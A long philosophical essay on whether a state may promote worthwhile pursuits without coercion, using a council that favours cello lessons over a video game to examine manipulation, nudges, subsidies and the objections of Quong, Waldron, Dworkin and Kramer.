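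Schmidt accepts that single options can be harmful but denies that this shows people have too much choice. He points out that Dworkin's cases mostly concern one person who is temporarily worse off, and that a society can have good reason to expand choice even if doing so sometimes harms people. This is a good answer to anyone who wants fewer options in general, but a single counterexample is still enough to refute the assumption that a person who declines an option is always as well off as before. The council can usually expect adding an ordinary option, such as a music school, to be harmless, but it should check who will know about the option and how they will interpret a refusal.

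### How far enabling differs from making attractive

Enabling gives people an option they lacked, while making attractive improves an option they already have. A single subsidy can do both. Suppose a subsidy cuts the price of a cello lesson from £20 to £5. It enables a resident who could never have afforded £20 to take lessons, but only makes them more attractive to Dana, who could have paid the full price. The council may not know which residents are in which position.

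The distinction also differs from the one between policies that harm people who decline and policies that don't. Dana loses nothing by ignoring a cheap lesson, but she might lose a little by ignoring a new school that everyone else has joined. Both policies are usually harmless to people who decline, so if that harm is the concern, discouraging the game is the policy to worry about.

Enabling an option and making it more attractive differ in what the council has to believe. To open a music school where there was none, it needs to think only that music is good for many people and that the town lacks it. The school can succeed on those terms even if Dana never enrols, because she now has a more adequate range of options in Raz's sense. A subsidy for lessons that everyone could already afford is harder to justify. If nobody takes up lessons because of it, the council has merely given money to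 people who were learning anyway. If some people do, the subsidy has drawn them away from something else, and the council must think that they are better off for the switch.

This means the council must again rank pursuits. The claim that the cello is better may be easy to defend when it replaces an addictive game, but when it replaces pottery, the council is relying on a comparison between two good things that Chan's piecemeal judgements do not supply. It could avoid that comparison by also subsidising pottery, swimming, chess and other pursuits, so that it favoured a broad range of them over the game without favouring any one over the rest. This would be expensive, but towns do roughly the same when they run leisure centres.

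## Manipulation toward good ends

When Dana's council openly subsidises cello lessons, it leaves her to make up her own mind about them. It could also try to influence how she decides. Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The campaign that exaggerates the game's dangers does this, because it gives Dana false information to base her decision on. Raz thought that manipulation violates independence just as coercion does, so a council that gives up fines out of respect for Dana's independence cannot simply switch to manipulating her.

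Philosophers disagree about what it takes to pervert someone's decision. Suppose that people who want Dana to go back to the cello try five things:

1. The council puts up posters claiming that one player in fifty loses a home because of the game, when the true figure is one in five hundred.
2. It puts up a poster telling the true story of a local man who did lose his home.
3. An old friend tells Dana how disappointed her late cello teacher would be.
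4. The music school enrols her in free lessons and sends a letter explaining that she can cancel by replying.
5. The school sends her warm praise for a recording she once made, and times it for Sunday evenings because a member of staff knows that she is lonely then.

### Four accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, with a hidden message that makes viewers want a drink before they have thought about it. None of the five attempts would count, because Dana thinks about all of them at least a little. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to popularise nudges, gives a looser version in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016). He calls an influence manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage" people's ability to think a decision over. But deciding how much reflection is sufficient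 requires a view about how the council ought to treat Dana, and people who disagree about that will disagree about what is manipulative.

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the decision, and emotions ought to fit the situation. Noggle meant the ideals as the manipulator sees them, so if a press officer honestly believes the figure of one in fifty, he is mistaken but does not manipulate anyone. Others prefer an objective standard, on which he might manipulate Dana without realising it. Michael Klenk's proposal falls between these. He thinks manipulators are negligent, because they don't care whether their method shows people any reason to do what the manipulators want. That would cover an officer who never checked the figure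 because it looked good on a poster.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This explains why people who discover it often feel played. The usual objection is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Defenders of the account can reply that someone who recognizes a friend's guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. If she gives in, she still makes the decision herself, though for a bad reason.

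Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure that most people would easily resist can therefore be manipulative when someone uses it on a person they think cannot resist it.

The accounts give roughly these verdicts:

| Is it manipulation? | Too little reflection | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Hidden influence | Deception or weakness |
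|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated warning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she can easily spot the exaggeration | Yes |
| True but frightening story | Not if she also gets facts to weigh | Only if her fear outruns the danger | No | Only if it targets people who panic easily |
| Guilt about her teacher | Probably | Yes, if she has nothing to feel guilty about | No, if her friend's aim is obvious | Yes, if he is counting on her grief |
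| Default enrolment | Yes, if she never gets round to deciding | Usually no | No, if the letter is clear | Yes, if it relies on her putting things off |
| Timed praise | Probably | No, if she deserves it | Yes | Yes |

The guilt and the praise are the most revealing cases because the accounts disagree about them. If Dana's teacher never minded when pupils gave up, Dana's guilt is unwarranted, and Noggle can explain what is wrong with producing it. The hidden-influence account doesn't fault the friend here, because he is so obvious about what he is doing. The praise is all true and Dana's pleasure in it is appropriate, so Noggle's account has trouble finding a fault. But Dana would probably be upset to learn why the praise always came on Sundays. Both the hidden-influence account and Rudinow's explain this well.

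Each account has trouble with a case that another handles easily. Joining them with an "or" would fit ordinary usage better but would not explain why all these things count as manipulation. Noggle (2025) has since tried to explain this. He now thinks that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice that the person herself thinks unwise. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition will cover every case.

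Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, identifying the feature that bothers people and asking whether it is objectionable often matters more than defining manipulation. This seems right for the council and the music school. The complaint about the posters is that the figure is false, which the council can correct. Making the praise more accurate would not help, because the complaint there is that somebody is secretly using what he knows about Dana's loneliness.

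The frightening story is harder to judge, because feelings can help people appreciate facts. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs are not obviously manipulative, even when smokers already know the risks. The same could be true of the story about the man who lost his home, if Dana has never taken the danger seriously. But one vivid case can easily make a risk of one in five hundred feel like one in ten. The council could easily print the true figure beneath the story. If it left the figure out to frighten more people, that would be good evidence that it was trying to produce more fear than the facts support.

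### Whether a good end redeems the means

The council may say that it is only trying to help. Three quite different claims could be at stake in the reply.

The strictest view is that manipulation is always wrong, whatever it achieves. Few philosophers believe this, because of cases like an interrogator tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

On a more moderate view, manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. He has probably done the right thing, but it would have been better to persuade her honestly if he could. This view explains why he might reasonably feel uneasy afterwards. It also makes the exaggerated posters very hard to defend, because Dana is not in that sort of danger and the council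 could have printed accurate ones.

Even the moderate view may be slightly too strict. A film composer plays on the audience's emotions, and a footballer feints to send a defender the wrong way, but neither seems to need an excuse. Marcia Baron allows for such cases by defending a presumption against manipulation that some settings cancel altogether. A public information campaign seems unlikely to be such a setting, since people read it expecting to learn the facts.

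The last claim is that an influence is not manipulation if it improves a person's response to reasons. This follows fairly naturally from the way several philosophers, including Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, define manipulation, which is partly by its bad effect on how people deliberate or respond to their reasons. Moles (2015), in *Nudging for Liberals*, gives the example of food labels that print the amount of sugar in bold, which improve deliberation by drawing shoppers' attention to something worth noticing. He says much the same about photographs of starving children that help people grasp how widespread poverty is.

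This seems correct, but improving Dana's response to reasons is different from improving her choice. If the false posters lead her to give up the game, and giving it up is best for her, she has made a better choice for a bad reason. Renzo counts this as manipulation, because on his account people can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

In a trickier case, two errors cancel out. Suppose Dana thinks that only one player in five thousand loses a home. The council knows that she heavily discounts official warnings, so it says one in fifty and expects her to settle on roughly one in five hundred, which is correct. Her belief about the risk is now more accurate, but she also has a false belief about what the council found. If she repeats its figure to a more trusting neighbour, she will badly mislead him. She is also no better at judging the next warning. The council could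 instead have told her the true figure and explained how it knew.

Harm cannot fully explain why it would be wrong to manipulate someone for her own good, since she may, like Dana, end up better off. Loss of autonomy explains more, but a teacher might trick a pupil into taking a course that later gives her far more control over her life. Sarah Buss denies that manipulation takes away autonomy, because the victim still makes her own choice. She also thinks manipulation is common and often benign, especially in courtship.

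Renzo's explanation is that a manipulator uses someone's own capacity to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even when the manipulator's end is that the other person should do well. This is close to Raz's idea of independence and is the most persuasive explanation for Dana's case. If the council tricks her into playing the cello, her evenings may improve, but the council has decided how she will spend them and led her to think that she decided. But Renzo's explanation seems too severe for a friend who overpraises her first attempt at a scale to calm her nerves. Cohen would probably call that manipulation, but if it is, it hardly seems wrong.

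### Whether the achievement is still hers

Suppose the exaggerated posters work. Dana gives up the game, practises for two years and learns a Bach suite. Learning it was clearly her achievement. The posters affected why she started, but she did the practising herself, and people often start things because of a misunderstanding and are later proud of them.

Manipulation more easily undermines other goods. If the council secretly paid a member of the choir to be nice to Dana, Dana would have had pleasant evenings but not a friend, at least until the choir member came to like her. If a trick leads Dana to believe something true about music, she may not know it, because she would have believed it just as readily if it had been false. Resisting the temptation to play the game could itself be an achievement, but she cannot take much credit for it if she stopped playing only because she thought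 she would lose her home.

Autonomy is the hardest good to promote by manipulation. On Raz's view, a person cannot be an author of her life while she acts on someone else's hidden plan, even if she would have chosen the same thing. Manipulation might still increase her autonomy in the long run, as it does for the teacher's pupil. Raz accepted coercing people now to give them more autonomy later, so it is not obvious why he should reject manipulating them for the same purpose. One reason is that people can usually tell when the state is coercing them, and can complain or vote against it. They cannot object to manipulation they have not noticed, so officials can easily keep using it after it has stopped doing any good.

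Dana might find out about the posters years later and be glad that the council put them up. Her gladness would be some evidence that the posters did her good, and she might well forgive the council. The evidence would be much weaker if the council had also shaped the attitude behind her judgment. If months of timed praise taught her to think of herself as a musician and to despise people who play games, her gratitude might be another result of the manipulation.

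### Consent and disclosure

Consent in advance removes much of the objection to manipulation. If Dana asks her friend to nag her about practising, and to mention her old teacher whenever she makes excuses, the friend is helping her carry out her own plan. She does not need to know exactly when he will do it for her consent to count. Similarly, someone who asks her family for a surprise party has agreed to a little deception without knowing the details.

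The council cannot easily get this kind of consent, because a poster reaches everyone in town and a majority vote for exaggerated warnings would not mean that Dana had agreed to them. Officials could usually ask her rather than argue that she would have consented, which is easy to say about anyone. Many medical ethicists also think that manipulation makes consent invalid, so if the school flattered Dana into agreeing to receive its messages, her agreement would not excuse the flattery.

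If manipulation is hidden influence, telling Dana about it should remove it, but if it consists in producing faulty beliefs or emotions, telling her may make no difference. Moles describes a child who exaggerates her crying to get more cake. Her father knows what she is doing but gives in because he can't bear the noise. Similarly, Dana's friend could say "I am trying to make you feel guilty" and still succeed. Disclosure would defeat a lie, however, because a poster whose figure was marked as false would mislead nobody.

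It is also unclear how much an influencer has to disclose. The music school could tell Dana that it wants her to come to lessons, that it enrolled her automatically for that reason, or that people tend to stay enrolled because they put off cancelling. The first is obvious, and the last is more than most organisations would say. A sensible test is whether she would be surprised to learn what the school had left out. She probably expects a music school to want to keep its pupils, but she would be surprised to learn that it times its compliments for when she is lonely.

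### Nudges and easy resistance

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any options or significantly changing their costs. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when their surgeon says that 90 per cent survive it than when he says that 10 per cent die. Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the term, wanted governments to use such effects to help people choose better by their own standards. The default enrolment is a nudge, and so is putting healthy food at eye level in a canteen or a favoured activity at the top of a list.

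Some defenders of nudges say that they cannot be manipulative because some influence is unavoidable. The surgeon must describe the risk somehow, and the canteen must put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with a passenger on a packed underground train who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the doors just as they close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the push. Similarly, the surgeon has to choose some form of words, but getting the patient to agree doesn't have to be his reason for choosing it.

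Moles has a better defence. He accepts that some nudges are manipulative, such as a label warning that potatoes contain L-ascorbic acid, which would put people off by making vitamin C sound like a dangerous chemical. Other nudges exploit weaknesses that people already have. He calls this "cognitive opportunism" and is unsure whether it counts as manipulation, since it does not make anyone's reasoning worse. Defaults are of this kind. The school's default exploits Dana's habit of putting things off, but the school did not create that habit. He does not think this makes defaults acceptable. A customer can object to a salesman who waits until she is exhausted, even though he did not tire her out.

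He thinks many nudges are permissible because they are easy to resist. In his view, manipulation and opportunism are wrong partly because they subject one person to another's will. If Dana can avoid the lessons with almost no effort, whatever she does still reflects her own will. He borrows Yashar Saghai's account of easy resistance, which requires that Dana be able to become aware of the influence and stop herself from responding to it, and that her situation not undermine either ability.

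This is convincing for people who know what they want. If Dana dislikes the idea of lessons, she will cancel them. It is less convincing for people who never look at the letter, and the default affects them most. Someone can be able to resist an influence but never have an occasion to do so. The timed praise may fail the test altogether, since loneliness could make it harder for Dana to notice or ignore what the school is doing.

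Moles's defence also would not justify everything Dana's council wants. He thinks a nudge must serve a legitimate goal, and he rejects perfectionism, so he would not allow the council to enrol people in lessons on the grounds that music is good for them. He is defending nudges that help people do their duty to others or act on plans they already have. In his example, a man hesitates to save a drowning child because he thinks the water is cold, and Moles thinks it is permissible to lie to him and say it is warm. Dana has no duty to play the cello, but if she has been meaning to start again and keeps forgetting to sign up, Moles could probably accept the default for her sake. A perfectionist could borrow his point about easy resistance and add a longer list of legitimate goals, but would have to defend that list separately.

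### How powerful nudges are

The argument about nudges would matter much less if they hardly ever changed what people did. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in the corrected version, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish trials in which a nudge worked, which inflates the average. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and estimated an average effect of only 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. They found that the effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does very little.

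Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining all the trials that two large American "nudge units" had run for government bodies. In those 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 8.7 points in a comparison group of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the difference to selective publication.

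The government trials are the best guide to what an ordinary council letter would do. If Dana's council sent one to 10,000 residents and it had the average effect, about 140 more of them would sign up for lessons. That could be well worth the postage. But the nudge units seldom tried changing the default, which often has a much larger effect. Moles mentions that many more people join retirement savings plans when their employers enrol them automatically. Enrolling residents in music lessons by default might therefore move far more people than a letter, though some of them would presumably never turn up.

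A small average effect is consistent with nudges being easy to resist, but also with most people throwing the letter away unread. Weak effects also make deceptive nudges harder to justify, because there is less benefit to weigh against the deception. If the posters lied, the council would have lied to all 10,000 residents in order to influence 140.

Experiments on disclosed defaults are more encouraging. George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The researchers told some of them about the default before they chose, and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that a default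 increased donations to climate protection, and that telling people about its likely influence or its purpose did not significantly weaken the effect.

These results remove one excuse for secrecy, since the music school could explain its default without losing many pupils. They do not show that disclosure makes a default harmless. People may keep a default they know about because they take it as a sensible recommendation, which means they are responding to a reason. But if they keep it because they still can't be bothered to change it, the school is still exploiting that weakness, though now openly. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and it probably differs from person to person.

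The school could avoid the question by giving up the default. An article in The New Republic suggests that for important decisions, such as whether to become an organ donor, an institution can require people to choose and give them a short explanation of the options. Cello lessons are much less important, and a town that demanded a decision about every worthwhile activity would tire its residents. But the council could add a yes-or-no question about free lessons to a form that Dana already has to fill in. This would probably recruit fewer pupils than automatic enrolment, but nobody would be in the class merely because she had forgotten to reply.

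## The objection that perfectionism without force still disrespects citizens

Suppose Dana's council gives up force, deception and automatic enrolment. It taxes residents to fund music and says openly that it does so because music is good for people. Several liberal philosophers think this council would still disrespect Dana. Jeremy Waldron and Jonathan Quong say it would be manipulating her. Quong adds that it would be treating her like a child, and Ronald Dworkin thinks it would be taking over a decision that belongs to her.

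### Manipulation by subsidy

In 1989 Waldron wrote that "messing with the options that one faces" can be a kind of manipulation. He thought people should choose an activity for its merits. When the council makes cello lessons cheap, it gives Dana a reason to play that has nothing to do with music. In his view, it also insults her by treating her as unable to judge the merits for herself.

Quong turned a similar thought into an argument against Raz in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong’s Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains the argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

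1. One person manipulates another if he deliberately changes her options to get her to choose something she would not otherwise have chosen, and she would rather have kept the options she had.
2. A state does this to its citizens when it taxes them to subsidise a pursuit it thinks worthwhile.
3. Manipulation violates people's independence, just as coercion does.
4. Anyone who rejects coercion for the sake of independence, as Raz did, must therefore reject such subsidies as well.

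Quong's definition of manipulation, which he took from Nozick, concerns what options people have and what they must give up to take them, not whether their reasoning is corrupted. Unlike the posters that exaggerated the game's dangers, an open subsidy hides nothing and creates no false beliefs, so Raz could fairly say that this isn't what he meant by manipulation. But Raz objected to manipulation because it subjects one person's will to another's, and Quong can ask whether a state does the same when it rearranges people's options to get the choices it wants.

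To see what someone might complain about, suppose a government takes $20 from each citizen and uses the money to cut the price of a concert ticket from $50 to $30. A man who had $100 to spend on his evenings now has $80. This is what he can spend on everything else:

| Concerts he attends | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $80 | −$20 |
| One | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Two | $0 | $20 | +$20 |

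If he does not want to go to concerts, he is $20 poorer. The cheap ticket does not compensate him, because buying one leaves him with a concert and $50, which he could have had before the government did anything.

Now suppose he values a concert at $40. He used to stay at home because a ticket cost $50. At $30 he will go, and the government can count him as a success. But he ends up with $50 and a concert worth $40 to him, which by his own reckoning is $10 worse than the $100 he started with. The government has moved him to an outcome that he could have chosen before but turned down.

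A woman who goes to two concerts cannot make this complaint. She is $20 better off, so she would not prefer the old arrangement, and on Quong's definition the government has not manipulated her. If citizens buy one ticket each on average, her gain comes from people who stay at home. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, notes that the usual perfectionist policies, such as support for galleries and performance art, seem to cater to middle-class pastimes. The people who lose $20 may therefore be those least able to afford it.

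### Whether the money was his to keep

Quong's comparison assumes that the man had a right to all of his $100. Billingham credits the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer with pointing out that this begs the question against Raz, who thought that people owe one another an adequate range of options. If the man owes $20 towards such a range, he was entitled to only $80. The right comparison is then between having $80 when tickets cost $50 and having $80 when they cost $30. The lower price cannot leave him worse off, whatever he wants to do.

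Quong cannot dismiss this reply as irrelevant, because he defines manipulation relative to a morally acceptable starting point. But, as Billingham accepts, the reply works only if people would lack adequate options without the subsidy, so it fails in a town that already has plenty of music. It also more easily justifies making the man help pay for a concert hall than making him help pay for a discount to attract people who could already afford to go.

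*In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) answers Quong by arguing that an autonomous person must be responsible for how her life goes, and that successful coercion always makes her less so. This would give Raz a reason to reject coercion without necessarily rejecting subsidies, since a man who goes to a concert because the price has fallen seems fully responsible for going. But a £5 fine again looks much like a £5 tax, since Dana would be about as responsible for giving up the game in either case.

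### Choosing for the wrong reasons

Waldron thinks that Dana should take up the cello because of the music, and that a low price encourages her to do it for a worse reason. His worry doesn't depend on who had a right to the money.

Moked, who argued that mild taxes do not coerce, also replies to this objection that a subsidy need not mislead anyone about what an activity is worth. Dana can know that lessons are cheap because the council pays for them. He also imagines a composer deciding between concert music and advertising jingles. A state grant for concert music gives her a reason unrelated to the quality of the work, but so does the high pay for jingles. If such reasons spoil a choice, they do so whether they come from the state or an advertising company.

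A subsidy can even make money matter less in people's decisions. If Dana longs to play the cello but worries about spending £20 a week, a lower price lets her decide based on what she thinks of the cello. A neighbour who tries a lesson only because it is cheap has a poor reason for starting, but he may continue because he comes to value playing.

For people who dislike an activity, Moked again relies on keeping incentives mild. A man who hates concerts will stay home even if a subsidy cuts the ticket price from $50 to $30, so he can complain about paying for the subsidy but not about being steered.

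### Quong on paternalism

Quong asks why the council needs to act at all, even if it manipulates nobody. Suppose wealth is justly distributed, so Dana has her fair share. If playing the cello is good for her, she can pay for lessons. Perfectionists who still want a subsidy seem to think that she would otherwise spend her share badly, perhaps because she doesn't see what is valuable, or sees it but gives in to temptation.

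Quong calls an act paternalistic if one person tries to improve another's welfare in some situation, and does so because he judges that she will not manage it well herself. An act can meet this definition without reducing anyone's freedom. In one of Quong's examples, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. Her offer is paternalistic even though it gives him an extra option.

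With this definition, the argument is:

1. Where people have fair shares, the state has to promote worthwhile pursuits only if people would otherwise pursue their own good badly.
2. A state that promotes them for this reason acts paternalistically.
3. Paternalism treats adults as if they lacked the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life.
4. Treating citizens in this way denies their status as free and equal, so it is wrong unless something outweighs it.

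#### Reasons to subsidise that imply nothing about anyone's judgement

Quong allows an exception to the opening premise for public goods. A street lamp, for example, lights the road for people who have not paid for it, and one person's use does not reduce the light available to others. Sensible people may each leave others to pay, so a state can provide lamps without thinking badly of anyone's judgement. Quong thinks this exception covers few of the things that perfectionists want to fund. A concert hall, for instance, can turn away people without tickets, and it has a limited number of seats.

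Kramer thinks the exception covers more than this. He imagines a government paying for a festival to build fellowship among citizens. If it charged for entry, people would meet as customers, and the fellowship would not develop. Billingham adds that an adequate range of options may itself be a public good. Suppose a town has a cinema, a theatre and a dance hall, and most residents usually prefer the cinema. Each may be choosing sensibly, and no single ticket would save the theatre. But the theatre may close, and then the dance hall, leaving everyone with less choice than they wanted. The council could keep the theatre open without supposing that anyone had made a mistake.

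This is a good but partial answer to Quong. It fits the music school very well, and it fits a subsidy that keeps a school from closing. It does not fit a discount for Dana when the school is full and she merely prefers the game. A neutralist could also accept something close to it, since the council might keep the theatre open simply because residents want the choice. The policy is distinctively perfectionist only if the council would save the theatre but let an equally popular betting shop close.

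Tahzib argues that citizens have a right to fair conditions for a flourishing life and that states therefore have a duty to provide them, though people remain responsible for what they do with those conditions. He thinks fair shares cannot be worked out before asking about good lives, because what counts as fair depends partly on what people need to live well. Even a society that distributed money as Rawls recommended might fall short, for instance by allowing constant advertising that draws people towards possessions and away from other things. On this view, a council that supports music is giving Dana what it owes her, so it need not think that she runs her life badly.

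To defend this right, Tahzib uses Rawls's own device of asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their idea of a good life. He thinks that, once they had secured their basic liberties and a fair distribution of wealth, they would want social conditions that help people achieve moral, intellectual and artistic excellence, because they would be as unwilling to risk their flourishing as their freedom. In *A perfectionist original position?*, Laborde (2024) calls Tahzib's later attempt to combine perfectionism with this kind of social contract ingenious but unstable.

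Even if there is such a right, it supports the school better than the discount. A person can usually decline what others owe her, so a council that lowered the price again each time Dana said no would be doing more than it owed her.

#### Whether it is insulting to expect mistakes

Kramer also denies that subsidies imply anything about people's abilities. A shopkeeper sets her prices by guessing what customers are disposed to buy, and nobody thinks she insults them. Kramer sees no reason to judge a government differently when it does the same. Billingham replies that the shopkeeper acts for her own good, not her customers'. He also thinks that Quong's "ability" covers dispositions, such as a tendency to give in to temptation. The boyfriend could finish his paper without the dinner, but the woman still expects him to choose badly.

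Billingham's reading clarifies Quong's definition but makes the supposed wrong seem less serious. If paternalism requires only the expectation that someone will choose badly, then a wife who reminds her forgetful husband to see the dentist is paternalistic, and it is odd to say that she has denied his equal status. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is always presumptively wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness. Quong could reject such a broad duty, but he would still have to say that many ordinary acts of kindness need justification.

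Wall replies more directly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism. He suggests that presuming someone can make mistakes is no insult, because everyone can. States routinely presume that citizens can be mistaken about justice. When a state enforces one side of a dispute about inheritance or taxation, it implies that the citizens on the other side are wrong, but not that they lack a sense of justice.

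Quong argues that laws about justice don't presuppose that citizens are deficient, because even people with an excellent sense of justice need a state to coordinate them and to assure them that others will do their part. This explains why there must be *some* law about inheritance, but not why the state may choose a particular law that thoughtful people think unjust. When it chooses such a law, the state has to tell those people that it disagrees with them. If it can do so respectfully, it is hard to see why telling Dana that music is worth supporting must degrade her.

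People's moral status also should not depend on how well they choose, since some people choose much better than others. Their *social* status is easier to lower. A letter offering free lessons to people who spend too long gaming could lower it if their neighbours found out. Wall's argument from fairness carries some risk of the same effect. As Tahzib reports it, Wall thinks that state lotteries are unfair because people who are worse off tend to be worse at making decisions, and so suffer more from bad options. A council might have evidence for this, but a minister who announced it as the reason for a policy would probably insult many people.

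The philosopher Chris Mills would revise the last premise. According to Billingham, Mills thinks Quong's account of what is wrong with paternalism relies on Rawls's view of what citizens should respect in one another. Someone who cares most about autonomy could object to paternalism that damages autonomy but accept paternalism that protects it. Quong replies that reasonable people disagree about how much autonomy matters, but this is a problem only for those who already think a state must justify its policies on uncontroversial grounds. An autonomy-based view would excuse the council if the game had taken over Dana's evenings against her own plans, but it would give the council a weaker excuse if she had calmly decided that she prefers the game.

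### Dworkin's right to ethical independence

Ronald Dworkin's later argument applies even if the council has made nobody poorer and judged nobody incompetent. He starts from the idea that each person is responsible for deciding how to live, as long as she allows others the same freedom. He accepts that other people's examples and opinions will influence her, but insists that the culture around her should develop "organically by the decisions of millions of people", not because a majority uses politics to impose its ideals. If the council promotes the cello because most councillors think it better than the game, it takes over part of Dana's responsibility, even if nobody has to play.

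This explains an intuition that the other arguments do not. Dana might be happy with cheap lessons and still think the council should have no opinion about how she spends her evenings. But councils affect how people live even when they have no such opinions. If the last bus leaves at nine, fewer people will go to concerts and more will stay at home with a game. George Sher, a philosopher who defends perfectionism, argued in 1997 that every government shapes its citizens' preferences and gives them incentives, whether it means to or not. He concluded that doing so deliberately does not reduce their autonomy any further.

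Wall takes this further by arguing that if the council does nothing, people will still form their tastes under pressures of some kind, and these may be bad for clear thinking. If the makers of Dana's game spend heavily on keeping people at their screens, a council that supports music might leave her freer to consider what she wants to do. Her present surroundings did not develop organically in any very attractive sense either. Dworkin could reply that the council claims to speak for her and spends her taxes, while the company does neither. That difference is real, but it supports an objection to the council's presumption more than to its effect on her choices.

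### Whether doing it on purpose adds a wrong

Two town councils might each raise the price of an evening of the game by £1. One does so unintentionally, through a general tax to repair the roads. The other does so in order that people will play less. Dana would have the same options in either town. If autonomy depended only on options and clear thinking, she would have no more to complain about in one than in the other, as Sher says.

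Still, the purpose of a tax affects how the council responds when people don't change their habits. If Dana plays as much as before, the council has no reason to care if the tax was for roads, but it has a reason to raise a tax that was meant to make her play less. The council may then keep adjusting her circumstances until she does what it wants, which is much closer to subjecting her to another's will. A perfectionist council could reduce this danger by fixing the tax or subsidy in advance and leaving people alone if they don't respond to it.

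The state's purpose also sends citizens a message, and how insulting it is depends on what respect for people requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two possibilities. One is that the state should respect people's ability to reason by giving them good reasons for what it does. The other is that it should also respect the views they have reached, at least if they reached them sensibly and those views are part of who they are. Martha Nussbaum defends something like the second view. She thinks that when a state disparages people's deepest doctrines, it suggests they are worth less than other citizens.

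Nussbaum's concern is very plausible about religion. A Catholic in a state that subsidised Protestant churches on the grounds that Protestantism is true would have good reason to feel like a second-class citizen. Few people are attached to a game in the way a Catholic is attached to their faith, so a council that calls music a better pastime is unlikely to insult them as deeply. If respecting people only means respecting their ability to reason, the council can do so by explaining publicly why it values music and listening to the replies. But a discount doesn't give Dana an argument for music, and it may bring her to a lesson whether or not she has read the council's reasons, so Waldron's complaint keeps some force.

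Perfectionists can accept a narrower right than Dworkin's. Wall suggests that people have a right to make the important decisions that shape their lives, presumably including whom to marry and what to believe, but not a right against every official effort to promote the good. A subsidy for cello lessons leaves all such decisions to Dana. Dworkin would rightly say that small influences add up to a culture. But it is not clear that the culture is worse for Dana because elected councillors helped make it, provided that she can vote against them and ignore their advice.

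### Kramer's busybody

Kramer's own objection to most perfectionists is unusual because it is about the character of the state, not about what happens to citizens. In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), he compares a government that tries to improve its people to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. The fudge is delicious, and nobody has to eat it. But Kramer thinks she is grandiose, because she concerns herself with things that are none of her business, and feeble, because she can be satisfied with her own life only if other people respond to her efforts.

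Kramer thinks a government with this attitude always acts wrongly, even if it does not disrespect any particular citizen. By attributing the attitude to a government, he means that its policy makes most sense as the product of such an attitude, whatever officials privately feel. He thinks the state may still promote excellence, including by supporting the arts, because people can take warranted pride in belonging to a society that achieves it. A government that follows Kramer and a busybody government might therefore pay for the same orchestra, the first so that everyone has something to be proud of and the second so that people like Dana will improve themselves.

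Tahzib answers that the comparison assumes what Kramer needs to prove. The busybody is annoying because her neighbours' habits are not her business. If states have a duty to help citizens live well, as Raz and Wall believe, a state that does so is more like a magistrate than a busybody. Unlike a busybody, an elected government is also not self-appointed. Tahzib also doubts whether a bad attitude makes an act wrong. Someone who gives smugly to famine relief shows a flaw in her character, but her donation is still permissible.

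Kramer has replied that a state shows its strength by what it can safely ignore, such as how people spend their evenings. Tahzib asks what danger "safely" refers to. If it is the collapse of society, many states can also safely ignore social injustice, which Kramer does not want them to do. If it is the loss of something important, perfectionists will say that wasted lives are such a loss.

This defeats Kramer's objection as a general argument, though it doesn't show that the duty exists. The picture of the busybody is still useful for judging how a council behaves. If a council opens a music school and then leaves people to it, it has succeeded once there is somewhere to play. But if it counts the evenings Dana spends on the game and regards each one as a failure of policy, it has made itself dependent on her in just the way Kramer describes.

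### What each side has to concede

A neutralist has to concede that an honest subsidy does not corrupt anyone's reasoning, and that whether it wrongs people by changing their options depends on what they already owed one another. She therefore needs a theory of justice before she can call the subsidy manipulative, and Raz will dispute that theory. She must also accept that a state cannot avoid influencing people's tastes. Her best remaining complaint is about the state's reasons for the subsidy, but she then has to explain why officials may tell citizens that they are wrong about justice but not about how to live.

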